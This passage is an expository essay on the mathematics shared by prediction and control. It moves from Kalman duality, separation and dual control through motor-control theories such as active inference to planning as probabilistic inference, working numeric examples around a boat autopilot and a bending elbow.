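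A bigger limit on the duality is that it turns the estimation problem for one system into the control problem for another. The boat's two equations match only because I gave the sensor's variance and the penalty on effort the same value. With a worse sensor of variance 6, $V$ settles at 3 and the correction gain falls to 1/3, while the feedback gain stays at 1/2. Someone who has designed the boat's filter still doesn't know how hard to push, since that depends on what fuel costs and how much the divers mind being off target. The duality is therefore a strong case of shared mathematics, and researchers have since extended it to many non-linear problems.

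### Why the two designs fit together

The autopilot can't see $x$, so by the *separation principle* it should apply the regulator's gain to the filter's estimate, as though the estimate were the true position. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the theorem that this rule has the lowest expected cost of all control rules that use only the readings so far. When the estimate is 3 metres east, the boat should move 1.5 metres west, whether the variance is 1 or 100.

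An uncertain autopilot has no reason to push more gently, because the expected value of $x^2$ is the square of the estimate plus the variance, and an action can change only the first part. If the engine moves the boat 1.5 metres west, the filter also subtracts 1.5 from its estimate, so the gap between the boat's true position and the estimate does not change. Since every action leaves the autopilot equally uncertain, it can choose the action from the estimate alone.

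The boat's average penalty per minute is 2 with a perfect sensor, 3 with the original noisy sensor, and 4 with the sensor of variance 6, although the feedback gain is 1/2 in all three cases. An autopilot that used no filter and moved halfway back according to the original sensor's raw reading would also average 4. If it moved back only 29 percent of the reading, it would average about 3.09, which is within 3 percent of the best possible controller with that sensor. This rule contains no estimate or forecast, so the example gives only weak support to the claim that steering depends on prediction.

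The theorem covers a single controller with full memory, known linear dynamics, a linear sensor and quadratic costs. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) shows that the initial uncertainty need not be Gaussian, although the filter is harder to compute when it isn't. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), early proofs were often faulty because they did not account for the fact that a non-linear control rule can make the state non-Gaussian, so the usual filter may not apply. The paper gives a rigorous proof and extends the principle to a wider class of noise, where the average of $x$ given all the readings replaces the Kalman estimate.

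Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, add that the designer must know the noise variances and every outside force. They criticize brain models built on the separated scheme for this reason. In their simulation, a controller had to bring a block on a frictionless surface to rest at a target. The controller succeeded until they added a force that was missing from its model. The block then moved away from the target, and the filter's estimates of the block's path were also wrong.

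The boat would have the same trouble if its designer had left a steady eastward current of 1 metre per minute out of the model. It would settle on average 3 metres east of the wreck, while the filter would estimate 2 metres. Each minute the autopilot would push the boat a metre west and the current would carry it back. An engineer who suspects such a current can add its speed to the state, and the filter will then estimate that speed too.

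### Acting in order to learn

Separation can fail even with a correct model if actions affect what the sensor measures. For example, the boat might find its position at night by shining a lamp on a buoy. The lamp uses power and doesn't move the boat, so a regulator designed as if $x$ were known exactly would never switch it on, and the filter would get no measurements.

*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which one input takes effort without moving the state. The separated controller sets that input to zero and then follows a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the state. The systems in this work differ only slightly from the boat example, because the reading is still linear in the state for any given action. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) traces the failure to the estimation error,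 which now depends on the control input. The separated controller is still optimal in some of these systems. In others it does worse than the best rule, and it can even be a local maximum of the cost, so small changes to it in any direction would help.

The failure is more extreme when the effect of an action is unknown. Suppose a mechanic has refitted the boat's engine and may have wired it backwards, so that a command to move $u$ metres east moves the boat by $bu$, where $b$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of $b$ is zero, so a controller that treats this average as the true value will leave the engine off, as if it had no effect. The boat's movements then provide no evidence about the wiring, so the average stays at zero and the controller never acts. The 50 percent forecast was right given the evidence, but the controller should not have based its action on the average.

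A small trial would have solved the problem. Say the boat is 6 metres off, with no current and a perfect sensor. Leaving the engine off adds a penalty of 36 every minute for as long as the job lasts. Commanding a move of 0.1 metres adds 0.02 for effort, and by the next minute the autopilot can determine which way the engine is wired. It can then bring the boat back in the usual way for a further penalty of about 72, making the total about 108.

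The trial has to be larger in the random current. If the autopilot judges the wiring by the direction the boat moves, a command of 0.1 metres identifies the wiring correctly only 54 percent of the time. A command of 2 metres does so 98 percent of the time, with an effort penalty of 8. How much effort a trial warrants depends on how noisy the system is and how long the answer will be useful.

The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum named this problem *dual control* in 1960. According to *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (2020), an action has a directing effect on the state and a probing effect on what the controller knows. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes dual control from adaptive control, which learns only from past observations. A dual controller also takes into account the observations its actions will produce.

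Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study the version in which the unknown effect can be any number and the controller's belief about it is a bell curve. If that belief has variance $p$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then in the simplest case an action $u$ changes the variance to

$$p_{next} = p - \frac{p^2u^2}{\sigma^2 + p\,u^2}$$

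With $p = \sigma^2 = 1$, an action of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an action of 1 halves it, and an action of 3 cuts it to a tenth. Separation worked for the boat because the Kalman filter's variance equation did not contain the action $u$.

In principle, the controller can work back from the end as before, treating its belief as part of the state. It then compares actions by their immediate cost and the value of the belief each would lead to. In practice there are far too many possible beliefs for this, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general. The paper instead uses an exploration bonus, which is a reward for actions whose effects are still uncertain.

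It also points out that a controller close to the best one may not produce enough information to identify the system. The observer of the heated room had the same trouble telling a strong heater in a leaky room from a weak one in a snug room. If the autopilot always moves the boat halfway back, its record would fit equally well with a stronger engine on a boat that tends to move away from the wreck. Without experiments, the better the autopilot steers, the less anyone learns about what the engine does.

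Exact solutions exist for a few special cases. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) solves a worst-case version of the backwards engine, where an imaginary opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. If the system is unstable, no fixed linear rule can control it under both signs. The optimal controller compares its evidence about the parameters with a threshold that grows with the square of the distance from the target. If the evidence exceeds the threshold, the controller acts as though its best guess were true. Otherwise it explores by making its action partly random, which changes the action's direction but not its average squared size.

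A controller can learn a system's own dynamics by watching it, but it must apply an input to learn that input's effect. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, gives this as one reason for focusing on uncertainty about the input's effect. In his simulation of an unstable system, the controller does nothing for the first three steps because the state is in a region where exploring is not worthwhile. On the fourth, it applies one random input and quickly learns the unknown parameters, so its predictions depend on having steered the system.

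### Two controllers with different information

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen found that separation can fail even when everything is linear, quadratic and Gaussian and all the parameters are known. His example has two controllers that act once each. Suppose the boat starts at a random distance from the wreck, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The first controller measures the position exactly, but its fuel has a cost of $0.04u^2$. The second controller's fuel has no cost, but its sensor has an error variance of 1 and it has no access to the first controller's measurement. The total cost is the first controller's fuel cost plus the square of the final distance from the wreck.

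If both controllers use linear rules, the lowest penalty they can achieve is about 0.96. The penalty falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it for fuel, if the first controller moves the boat to exactly 5 metres east whenever it starts on the east side, and to 5 metres west otherwise. A reading of 4.2 then almost certainly means the boat is at 5, so the second controller moves it back by 5. The first controller's action serves as a message that makes the state easier for the second to estimate.

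Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have found exactly when such signalling helps. They write the first controller's fuel cost as $k^2u^2$, so $k$ is 0.2 here. If the standard deviation of the starting position is at most half that of the sensor's error, linear rules are always optimal. For the standard deviation of 5 metres in this example, their formula puts the boundary at about $k = 1.98$, roughly ten times the value here. They prove that, below the boundary, the first controller's best rule cannot consist of finitely many polynomial pieces, although a simple approximation may do almost as well. In a numerical search at 192 combinations of the two parameters, they found rules that beat the best linear ones at 39, all below the boundary.

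Lu and Li credit Ho and Chu with showing that linear rules remain optimal in such problems if each controller also knows everything that was known to the controllers whose actions affect its readings. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core of the difficulty remains even when the controllers have a separate communication channel. They also find that, in versions with bounded noise and with disturbances chosen by an adversary, rules that move the state to a few agreed positions can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

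## Moving an arm: motor commands or predictions

An arm is harder to steer than the boat. Its sensors are slow as well as noisy, and nobody designed its controller or wrote down the equations. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain computes commands, as the autopilot does, or sends the muscles a prediction of the sensory signals they are about to produce. To compare the theories, suppose someone sitting with one elbow at 90 degrees bends it to 60 degrees to bring a cup closer.

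### Three ways to bend an elbow

In the standard account, which neuroscientists took from control engineering, an *inverse model* in the brain works out what the muscles must do to produce a desired result. The command travels down the spinal cord, and a copy of it, the *efference copy*, goes to a *forward model*, which predicts what the movement will feel like.

The prediction helps because sensory signals arrive late. If the elbow bends at 100 degrees a second and signals about its position take a tenth of a second to reach the brain, the brain senses an angle of 75 degrees when the elbow is already at 65. The forward model can estimate that 10-degree change from the commands sent during the last tenth of a second. The brain then uses the corrected estimate to pick its next command, much as the boat's regulator used the filter. In the version called optimal control, it picks commands that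 minimize a cost function, such as the squared distance from 60 degrees plus the effort. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, credit Todorov and Jordan with showing that optimal control explains why people correct the deviations that interfere with a task and let the others vary.

William Powers, an American control engineer, left out the advance calculation. In the *perceptual control theory* of his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), a higher level of the brain sets a reference value for something the person perceives, such as 60 degrees for the angle of the elbow, and a lower level acts to cancel the difference between the perception and the reference. In a simplified example, the arm rests at 90 degrees when the muscle does nothing, each unit of muscle output bends it by one degree, and the output is 50 times the gap between the perceived angle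 and the reference. The elbow then settles at 60.6 degrees with an output of 29.4. If the hand holds a book heavy enough to straighten a passive arm by 20 degrees, the elbow settles at 61.0 degrees with an output of 49.0.

The output has risen by two thirds and the angle has barely changed, even though the loop contains no model of the arm or the book. Powers concluded that organisms control their perceptions rather than their actions. To find out what a person is controlling, he proposed disturbing various things and seeing which disturbances the person cancels. The loop has the same weakness as the simple thermostat, because it responds so strongly to late information that the arm would swing back and forth.

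*Active inference* grew out of predictive processing, whose main idea goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. He argued that the brain has to infer the causes of its sensations, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina. In the modern version, called predictive coding, each level of a hierarchy sends predictions to the level below and receives the errors in return. When someone reads, the level for words predicts letters, and the level for letters predicts lines and edges. Each level uses the errors to revise its predictions until little error remains.

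In perception, the brain removes a mismatch by changing its prediction. According to active inference, it can also remove one by moving. To move an arm from 90 degrees to 60, the brain predicts what the arm would feel like at 60 while receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints still signal 90. (The sense that depends on these receptors is called *proprioception*.) The reflex behind the knee jerk then moves the arm until the two match. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches, its receptors fire, and motor neurons in the spinal cord contract the muscle until the receptors fire less. Adams and colleagues propose that a prediction from the brain triggers the same reflex without a tap.

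### Action as descent on free energy

The mathematics uses a quantity called *free energy*. Let $s$ be what the senses report, $x$ the true angle of the elbow and $q(x)$ the brain's current probabilities for that angle. Let $p$ stand for the probabilities in the brain's model, including what it expects before it senses anything. Then

$$F = D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid s)\big) - \ln p(s)$$

The last term is the *surprise* of the sensation, which grows as the sensation becomes less probable under the model. The first term is the KL divergence between the brain's probabilities and the ones it should have after sensing $s$. Since a divergence is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise. Adams and colleagues say that an organism cannot calculate its surprise directly but can reduce free energy, which is an upper limit on surprise. It does so by changing $q$ through perception and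 $s$ through action.

With bell curves throughout, free energy comes down to two squared errors. If $\mu$ is the brain's best estimate of the angle and the model expects 60 degrees,

$$F = \tfrac12\pi_s(s-\mu)^2 + \tfrac12\pi_p(\mu-60)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The weights $\pi_s$ and $\pi_p$ are *precisions*, meaning one divided by the variance, for the senses and for the prior expectation. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, give one rule for perception and one for action. For an arm at rest they reduce to

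$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\,\pi_s\,(s-\mu)$$

where $a$ is the pull of the biceps. A stronger pull makes the angle smaller, so $\partial s/\partial a$ is negative. As long as the senses report a larger angle than the brain's estimate, the pull increases. Everything comes to rest when $s$ and $\mu$ are both 60.

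The factor $\partial s/\partial a$ shows which way a pull changes the sensation. The autopilot whose engine might be backwards had to experiment to learn this. In active inference, the brain does not need to know it, because the spinal cord already connects each stretch receptor to the muscle that relieves the stretch. In this theory, a predictor can therefore control movement, but only with a reflex that turns errors into the right movements.

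Whether the arm moves depends on the relative precision of the prior and the senses. While the elbow is still at 90 degrees, the best estimate of its angle is an average of the sensed 90 and the prior's 60, weighted by their precisions. If the prior is nine times as precise as the senses, the estimate is 63 degrees, which leaves a 27-degree gap for the reflex to close. If the senses are nine times as precise as the prior, the estimate is 87 and the gap is only 3. With a reflex of the same strength, a brief intention to move would then end before the arm had gone far, so to move the arm, the brain has to discount good evidence that it is not moving yet.

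Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that briefly believed it was exerting a force. The agent moved normally if the precision of its senses dropped sharply during the movement. When its senses and prior belief were equally precise, the movement was about half its full size, and when its senses were even more precise, the movement failed. They connect this with athletes who "choke" when they attend too closely to a practised movement.

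### Where the accounts differ

| | Standard account | Perceptual control theory | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to the spinal cord | Muscle command | Reference value | Predicted sensations |
| Copy of the command | Needed for the forward model | Not needed | Not needed |
| Separate cost function | Yes, in optimal control | No | No |
| Where the goal of 60 degrees is | In the cost function | In the reference value | In the prior expectation |

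All three accounts use feedback to correct errors, and someone watching only the elbow could have trouble telling them apart. If the prior in active inference is precise enough, $\mu$ stays at 60 regardless of sensory input. The action rule is then a version of Powers's, in which the muscle responds to the difference between a sensation and a fixed reference.

The missing cost function is less of a difference than it seems. A cost of $(x-60)^2/200$ is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 10. A theorist can therefore use the same mathematics and call it either an expectation or a preference, but has to explain where the number 60 comes from in both cases.

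Adams and colleagues also claim that active inference removes the need for a difficult inverse model, because the spinal cord can make a stretch receptor fire as predicted just by contracting the muscle that contains it. This is true of a single joint, but a person reaching for a cup starts from where the hand should go, and many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist positions would put it there. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) describes the same difficulty in speech, where the brain has to infer which position of the tongue and jaw would produce an intended sound. It describes learning and inverting this relation as an important remaining challenge for the theory. So the brain still has to solve part of the inverse problem when it chooses what to predict, even if it no longer has to solve it for each muscle.

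### The wiring of motor cortex

Adams and colleagues looked for evidence in the brain's wiring. In the visual system, connections going up the hierarchy mostly *drive* their targets, meaning they can make a cell fire, while those coming down mostly *modulate* them, changing how cells respond to other input. They argue that a command to a muscle needs a driving connection, while a prediction needs a modulatory one because what a movement will feel like depends on where the limb already is. They reviewed earlier studies, many on monkeys, to see whether the connections coming down through the motor system are driving or modulatory.

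In three monkeys, 11 to 31 percent of the cells that project to the forelimb area of primary motor cortex were in premotor cortex, and 1 to 17 percent were in a sensory region called area 5. Yet stimulating area 5 produced responses in 90 percent of the motor cells recorded, compared with 30 percent for premotor cortex. In the hierarchy that Adams and colleagues favour, premotor cortex ranks above primary motor cortex and area 5 ranks below it. Another experiment used a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to a signal only if the cell is already partly active. The drug affected 55 percent of the motor cells that responded to a higher motor area, but only 10 percent of those that responded to primary sensory cortex. Both results suggest that input from lower areas drives motor cells, while input from higher areas modulates their activity.

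Other findings fit less neatly. In sensory areas, connections going up and coming down tend to start in different layers of the cortex, while in motor areas both start largely in layer 3. Adams and colleagues found a difference only by comparing the proportions of cells in two layers. They also admit that the evidence on where the connections end comes from an "uncomfortably small number of reports".

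In *Reflections on agranular architecture*, Shipp, Adams and Friston (2013) use the idea to try to explain why layer 4, which relays ascending signals in sensory cortex, has almost disappeared from motor cortex. They say nobody had proposed a function for its absence. They suggest that the spinal cord fulfils most motor predictions, which leaves few errors to send up for correction.

This evidence counts against the idea that the brain sends simple commands to individual muscles, but it is weaker evidence that the descending signals are predictions. Optimal control theory specifies the best command for each state of the arm, but not the types of synapse involved. There are also older theories in which the brain sets a target and leaves the rest to reflexes. In Merton's *servo hypothesis*, described by Adams and colleagues, the brain specified a muscle's length and the stretch reflex brought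 the muscle to it. The hypothesis failed because nerves that should have acted in sequence acted together, and because the reflex was too weak.

In its successor, threshold control theory, the brain sets the muscle length at which the stretch reflex begins to act. The arm stops where the muscle's force balances the load, so the threshold is not a prediction of where the arm will end up. The anatomy seems to suit this theory about as well as it suits active inference. Weak reflexes are also a problem for active inference, and Adams and colleagues answer that the brain sends a second kind of prediction, about precision, which strengthens the reflex. They point out that direct connections from the cortex to motor neurons have their greatest effect in the small muscles of the hand, where the stretch reflex is weakest.

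### Why self-produced touch feels weaker

Experiments on touch test the efference copy more directly. A motor presses on a person's left index finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force. In one condition they press on the left finger with the right one, through a sensor. In the other they move a slider that controls the motor. *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction* reports results for 322 people. On average, they exceeded the original force by 1.198 newtons when pressing directly, but by only 0.052 newtons when using the slider. The effect appeared in 98 percent of them.

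In the usual explanation, described in *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, the brain predicts the touch from a copy of the movement plan and weakens any sensation that matches the prediction. People therefore press harder to get the same feeling. The paper cites an experiment by Kilteni and colleagues in which touch felt weaker when people moved actively but not when the movement was passive. According to *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, the effect also shrinks when the touch comes early or late, or when the touching finger is at a distance from the place where the touch is felt.

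Brown and colleagues use precision to explain the same illusion. If movement requires the brain to discount its senses, it will be less certain how strong a self-produced touch is. They assume that people report the lower end of their range of uncertainty. With a central estimate of 2 newtons, someone whose range is 1.8 to 2.2 reports 1.8, while someone whose range is 1.2 to 2.8 reports 1.2. With this assumption, their simulation produced a force-matching curve similar to the experimental one.

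The best evidence for their account comes from touches that no efference copy could predict. Touches applied by experimenters while people were moving, or up to 400 milliseconds before a movement began, also felt weaker. A general loss of precision explains this easily. But *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* notes that moving may also filter sensations independently of the efference copy. If so, the filter may explain why external touches feel weaker, and the force-matching illusion may still come from a specific prediction.

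Brown and colleagues have a harder time explaining why timing and place matter. In their model, the whole sensory channel loses precision for as long as the movement lasts, so a displaced touch should be weakened as much as a well-placed one. In the motor imagery paper, the effect also appeared in people who only imagined the movement, and someone who intends to keep still has no need to discount evidence of keeping still. A defender of active inference can reply that imagining a movement still sends predictions to the sensory areas, which weaken the touch. But then the immediate cause of the weakening is a specific prediction, as in the standard account, and the only remaining question is whether that prediction came from a copied command.

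Two other findings fit both accounts. *An improvement in perception of self-generated tactile stimuli* reports that magnetic stimulation of motor cortex made people better at judging their own touch, but motor cortex would be involved whether it sends commands or predictions. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* models the weakening of self-produced touch as division by a noisy motor prediction, which explains why such touch also varies more from trial to trial. The wider uncertainty in Brown and colleagues' account might also increase this variability.

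People with schizophrenia show less of the illusion and so match forces more accurately. Brown and colleagues imitated this by keeping the agent's senses precise and making its beliefs about its own movement even more precise. The agent moved and judged the forces well, but it wrongly inferred that something was pushing back. They compare this error to delusions of outside control. They also link the opposing force to paranoia, but concede that this stretches the argument.

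### Relearning a movement

In adaptation experiments, the researcher changes the result of a movement and people gradually adjust. Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, had people move a cursor to a target while a computer rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. When told to aim at a neighbouring target 45 degrees the other way, participants immediately hit the original target, but over the following trials the cursor drifted off it again. Some part of the motor system kept correcting the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went, even though the cursor had been landing on the right target.

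This result separates the error in reaching the target from the error in prediction, which the elbow example does not distinguish. A loop that cancelled only the distance between cursor and target would have had nothing left to correct. The drift makes sense if people learn from failed predictions even when they are hitting the target, which fits both the forward model and active inference.

Speech experiments compare those two more closely. A speaker says "head" into a microphone and hears it through headphones, altered to sound more like "had". If the change comes unpredictably, the speaker starts to compensate within a few hundred milliseconds. If it continues over tens of trials, the speaker adapts, and the altered pronunciation lasts for a while after the sound returns to normal. Two leading models of speech, DIVA and state feedback control, attribute compensation and adaptation to different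 processes. Bradshaw and colleagues propose a single process, in which the speaker revises how they expect a given mouth position to sound. Random changes make the speaker's hearing seem unreliable and lead to small revisions, while consistent changes lead to large ones.

Their account implies that even one altered word should affect later speech. Hantzsch and colleagues had pooled several studies, with more than 90 participants in all, and found that some compensation carried over to a normal trial straight after an altered one. Bradshaw and colleagues consider this arguably incompatible with the older models, which learn from consistent errors. The finding supports their account only modestly, since a forward model that learned a little from every error would produce the same effect. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet used active inference to simulate compensation and adaptation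 in speech.

Speakers also compensate more for a change that pushes the sound into a different vowel than for one of equal size that doesn't, though they compensate for both. DIVA predicts no response to a change that stays within the target region, and state feedback control predicts equal responses to both changes. If the brain predicts a probability distribution over acceptable sounds, it would respond to both changes, but more strongly to the one that crosses into another vowel. Bradshaw and colleagues note that other models with probability distributions can also explain this result, including ones that keep motor commands.

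The most distinctive claim of active inference is that movement depends on predicted proprioception, but the evidence for it is limited. Researchers have numbed people's mouths and found effects on speech that range from negligible to significant. But the anaesthetic probably removed mainly the sense of touch and left proprioception working, so Bradshaw and colleagues consider the claim hard to evaluate for now.

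### Is the prediction really a desire?

If a person's elbow is at 90 degrees and their brain keeps predicting 60 until the arm moves there, the person seems to want the elbow at 60. The prediction works like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, which guides what he buys. A detective recording the shopper's purchases would correct a mismatch by changing his own list, which here would mean changing the prediction to 90.

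Yon, Heyes and Press made the objection in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (2020), and Bradshaw and colleagues, including Press, restate it in terms of precision. A prediction with high precision resists the senses and acts as a desire, while the senses can revise one with low precision, so it acts as a belief. One prediction cannot do both at once, yet halfway through the movement a person can tell that the elbow is at 75 degrees and still want it at 60. People can also expect one outcome and hope for another.

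Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, replied to such worries in *Beyond Desire?* (2020). He argues that the theory can explain desire and motivation without a separate ingredient, through predictions that differ in level, time scale and precision. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer gave a more specific answer in a model of decisions, which Bradshaw and colleagues summarize. In the model, a lower-level error is the difference between the expected state and the current one, and it leads to revised beliefs. A higher-level error is the difference between the expected outcome of an action and the desired outcome, and it produces the intention to act.

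This stores a belief and a desire separately, in the same mathematical form, which answers the charge that active inference cannot represent them together. Bradshaw and colleagues also separate the two in their account of speech, where the expected sound of a mouth position changes with experience and the intended sound of the word stays fixed. Active inference therefore supports the claim that prediction and steering share their mathematics, but it still needs one set of probabilities that changes with evidence and another that doesn't.

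### The dark room

If organisms act to avoid surprise, they might be expected to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would violate a prediction. Friston, Thornton and Clark addressed this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), arguing that surprise depends on the model an organism already has. Suppose a woman's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to eating on any given day. A day with a meal has a surprise of 0.01, and a day without one has a surprise of 4.6. She can therefore lower her surprise by leaving the room to find food, however predictable the room is. Later versions of active inference also choose plans by their *expected free energy*, which favors plans likely to yield information and so provides another reason to leave.

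Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that this reply makes the theory too easy to defend. If people leave the room because they predict food and company, a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding a matching prediction. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that organisms expect to fare well and act to make those expectations come true.

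That does explain why people leave the room. But ordinary forecasts follow the evidence, and a starving woman has excellent evidence that she will not eat today. If her model still gives a meal a probability of 0.99, that number reflects her need, and evolution could have built it in for the same reason it gave her hunger. Someone who infers the 0.99 from her search for food cannot also use it to explain the search, just as Carla's trades could not show what she believed about a recession. Sun and Firestone's complaint then becomes a demand to measure the expectation separately, for example through the brain activity that follows a missed meal.

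## Planning by probabilistic inference

Conditioning is usually used to infer a likely cause from an observed effect. In the heated room, a falling thermometer raised the probability of an open window from 20 to 60 percent. A planner can use the same calculation to choose an action, by treating success as already observed and inferring which action probably came before it. Machine-learning researchers call this *control as inference*. It requires a world model and a way to express the goal as a possible observation.

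### Conditioning on success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard construction. It adds a yes-or-no variable $O$ to every step of the world model, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal". For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a reward $r$,

$$p(O=1\mid s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)\big)$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this and leaves the problem unchanged. The planner then conditions on $O$ being 1 at every step. Multiplying the probabilities along a path adds the rewards in the exponent, so the path's probability becomes proportional to its probability in the world model times the exponential of its total reward.

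Suppose a walker wants to get home quickly, and every hour of walking counts as a reward of −1. She can cross a bridge, with routes home that take 4 and 5 hours, or a mountain pass, with routes that take 3 and 6. The planner weights each route by the exponential of its total reward. The two routes over the pass have 68 percent of the total weight, so the planner chooses the pass with a probability of 68 percent.

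The planner doesn't have to list every route. It can start at the end and calculate, for each place, the probability that all the remaining steps will be optimal. Levine calls these probabilities backward messages. Apart from a constant, the message is $e^{-3}+e^{-4}=0.068$ at the bridge and $e^{-1}+e^{-4}=0.386$ at the pass. Their logarithms are −2.69 and −0.95, close to the −3 and −1 that the quickest paths home would earn. The logarithm of a message therefore acts as a value function, which tells the planner what it is worth to be somewhere, as the coefficient $P$ did for the boat. When each action leads to one certain next state $s'$, the rules are

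$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

and the probability of an action is $\exp(Q-V)$. Conventional planning uses the same recursion with a plain maximum in place of the second formula.

The walker still goes over the bridge 32 percent of the time because this policy maximizes expected reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. Entropy matters less when rewards are larger in magnitude, so if each hour counted as −5, she would choose the pass 99 percent of the time.

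### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

The walker's choices settle everything that happens to her. Emanuel Todorov found a class of control problems that involve chance and still match an inference problem exactly. As Doya explains, the cost of acting in these problems is a KL divergence. It measures how far the controller moves the next-state probabilities from the "passive" ones that would hold if it did nothing. Write $p(s'\mid s)$ for the passive probabilities, $c(s)$ for the cost of being in a state and $v(s)$ for the lowest expected cost from there on. With $z(s)=\exp(-v(s))$,

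$$z(s)=e^{-c(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,z(s')$$

and the best next-state probabilities are proportional to $p(s'\mid s)\,z(s')$.

Suppose a boat with its engine off is equally likely to drift into a calm bay, which has a cost of 0, or onto rocks, which have a cost of 3. The values of $z$ are 1 for the bay and 0.05 for the rocks, and their average is 0.525. The best controller raises the chance of reaching the bay to 0.5/0.525, or 95 percent. Changing the odds this way has a cost of 0.50, and the remaining chance of hitting the rocks adds an expected cost of 0.14, for a total of 0.64. The expected total would be 1.5 if the boat drifted and 0.69 if the controller guaranteed that it reached the bay.

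The equation is linear in $z$, so a computer can solve it without searching over actions. Also, if the final values of $z$ in a new task are a mixture of those in two old tasks, the same mixture of the old solutions solves the new task.

An estimator also uses this equation to calculate how probable the later readings are from each state. The only change is that the probability of a reading replaces $e^{-c(s)}$. Kalman's duality matched a variance with a cost coefficient in linear systems with Gaussian noise. Todorov's version matches whole probability distributions with value functions for any passive dynamics. In his version, the estimation and control problems concern the same system, with no reversal of which components influence which.

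In exchange, the theorist must accept an unusual penalty on action. If the passive drift is a bell curve, the penalty for moving its centre by $u$ is $u^2$ divided by twice the variance, so the same shift carries a smaller penalty where the noise is larger. The controller also cannot produce a next state that is impossible under the passive drift.

### Optimistic inference

Todorov's controller can improve its odds by accepting a penalty, but a gambler's odds are fixed. Suppose a safe action pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 1. If we subtract 10 from every reward and apply Levine's formula, the safe action counts as a success with probability $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067. The gamble counts as a success with probability 0.1000, nearly all of it from the winning outcome. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on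 success picks the gamble 94 percent of the time.

That figure is correct as a description of past choices. If many people chose at random and someone then picked out those who succeeded, 94 percent of them would be gamblers. But almost all of those gamblers would also be winners, and nobody can choose to win. Conditioning on success raises both the probability of choosing the gamble and the probability that it wins, the latter from 10 percent to 99.96 percent. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can influence the world's dynamics, subject to a penalty. The error is usually called *optimistic inference*, and learned systems that condition on high scores can make it too.

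Levine's correction holds the world's odds fixed and optimizes only the policy. The two versions differ in where they take the average over next states:

$$\text{plain conditioning: } Q=r+\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big] \qquad \text{fixed odds: } Q=r+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The corrected weights are $e^5$ for the safe action and $e^1$ for the gamble, so the policy picks the safe action 98 percent of the time. Its expected reward is 4.93, compared with 1.25 under plain conditioning.

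The same error can occur without a lottery. In the boat example with a perfect sensor, the best autopilot moves halfway back to the wreck each minute, at an average penalty of 2. If we treat the penalties as negative rewards and condition on success, the average inferred move is only 15 percent of the distance. The inference also includes a helpful current that will carry the boat another 61 percent. The real current averages zero, so an autopilot that made the inferred moves would incur a penalty of about 3.7 a minute.

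Levine shows that the corrected method is still a form of inference: it looks for the distribution closest to the conditioned one among those that leave the world's dynamics unchanged. But setting this up requires specifying which variables the agent chooses. A forecaster doesn't need that distinction, because both events have the same status in a joint probability of gambling and winning. Control as inference does build a planner from a predictor and a reward, but it also needs this distinction, which the predictor's probabilities don't supply.

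### What kind of inference planning is

Researchers who spoke of "planning as inference" had in fact been using several different calculations, as Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out. They compare these by writing each as a search for the probabilities $q$ that maximize an expected log score plus some entropy. The log score is the same in every case, and only the entropy differs. Plain inference adds the entropy of the next state and the action together. Exact planning adds only the entropy of the next state once the action is known:

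$$H(x_1)+\sum_t H(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$$

Leaving out the entropy of the actions removes the bonus for choosing at random, so the walker would now always take the pass.

This change alone does not stop the planner from gambling. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also include a risk parameter $\lambda$, and their planner maximizes

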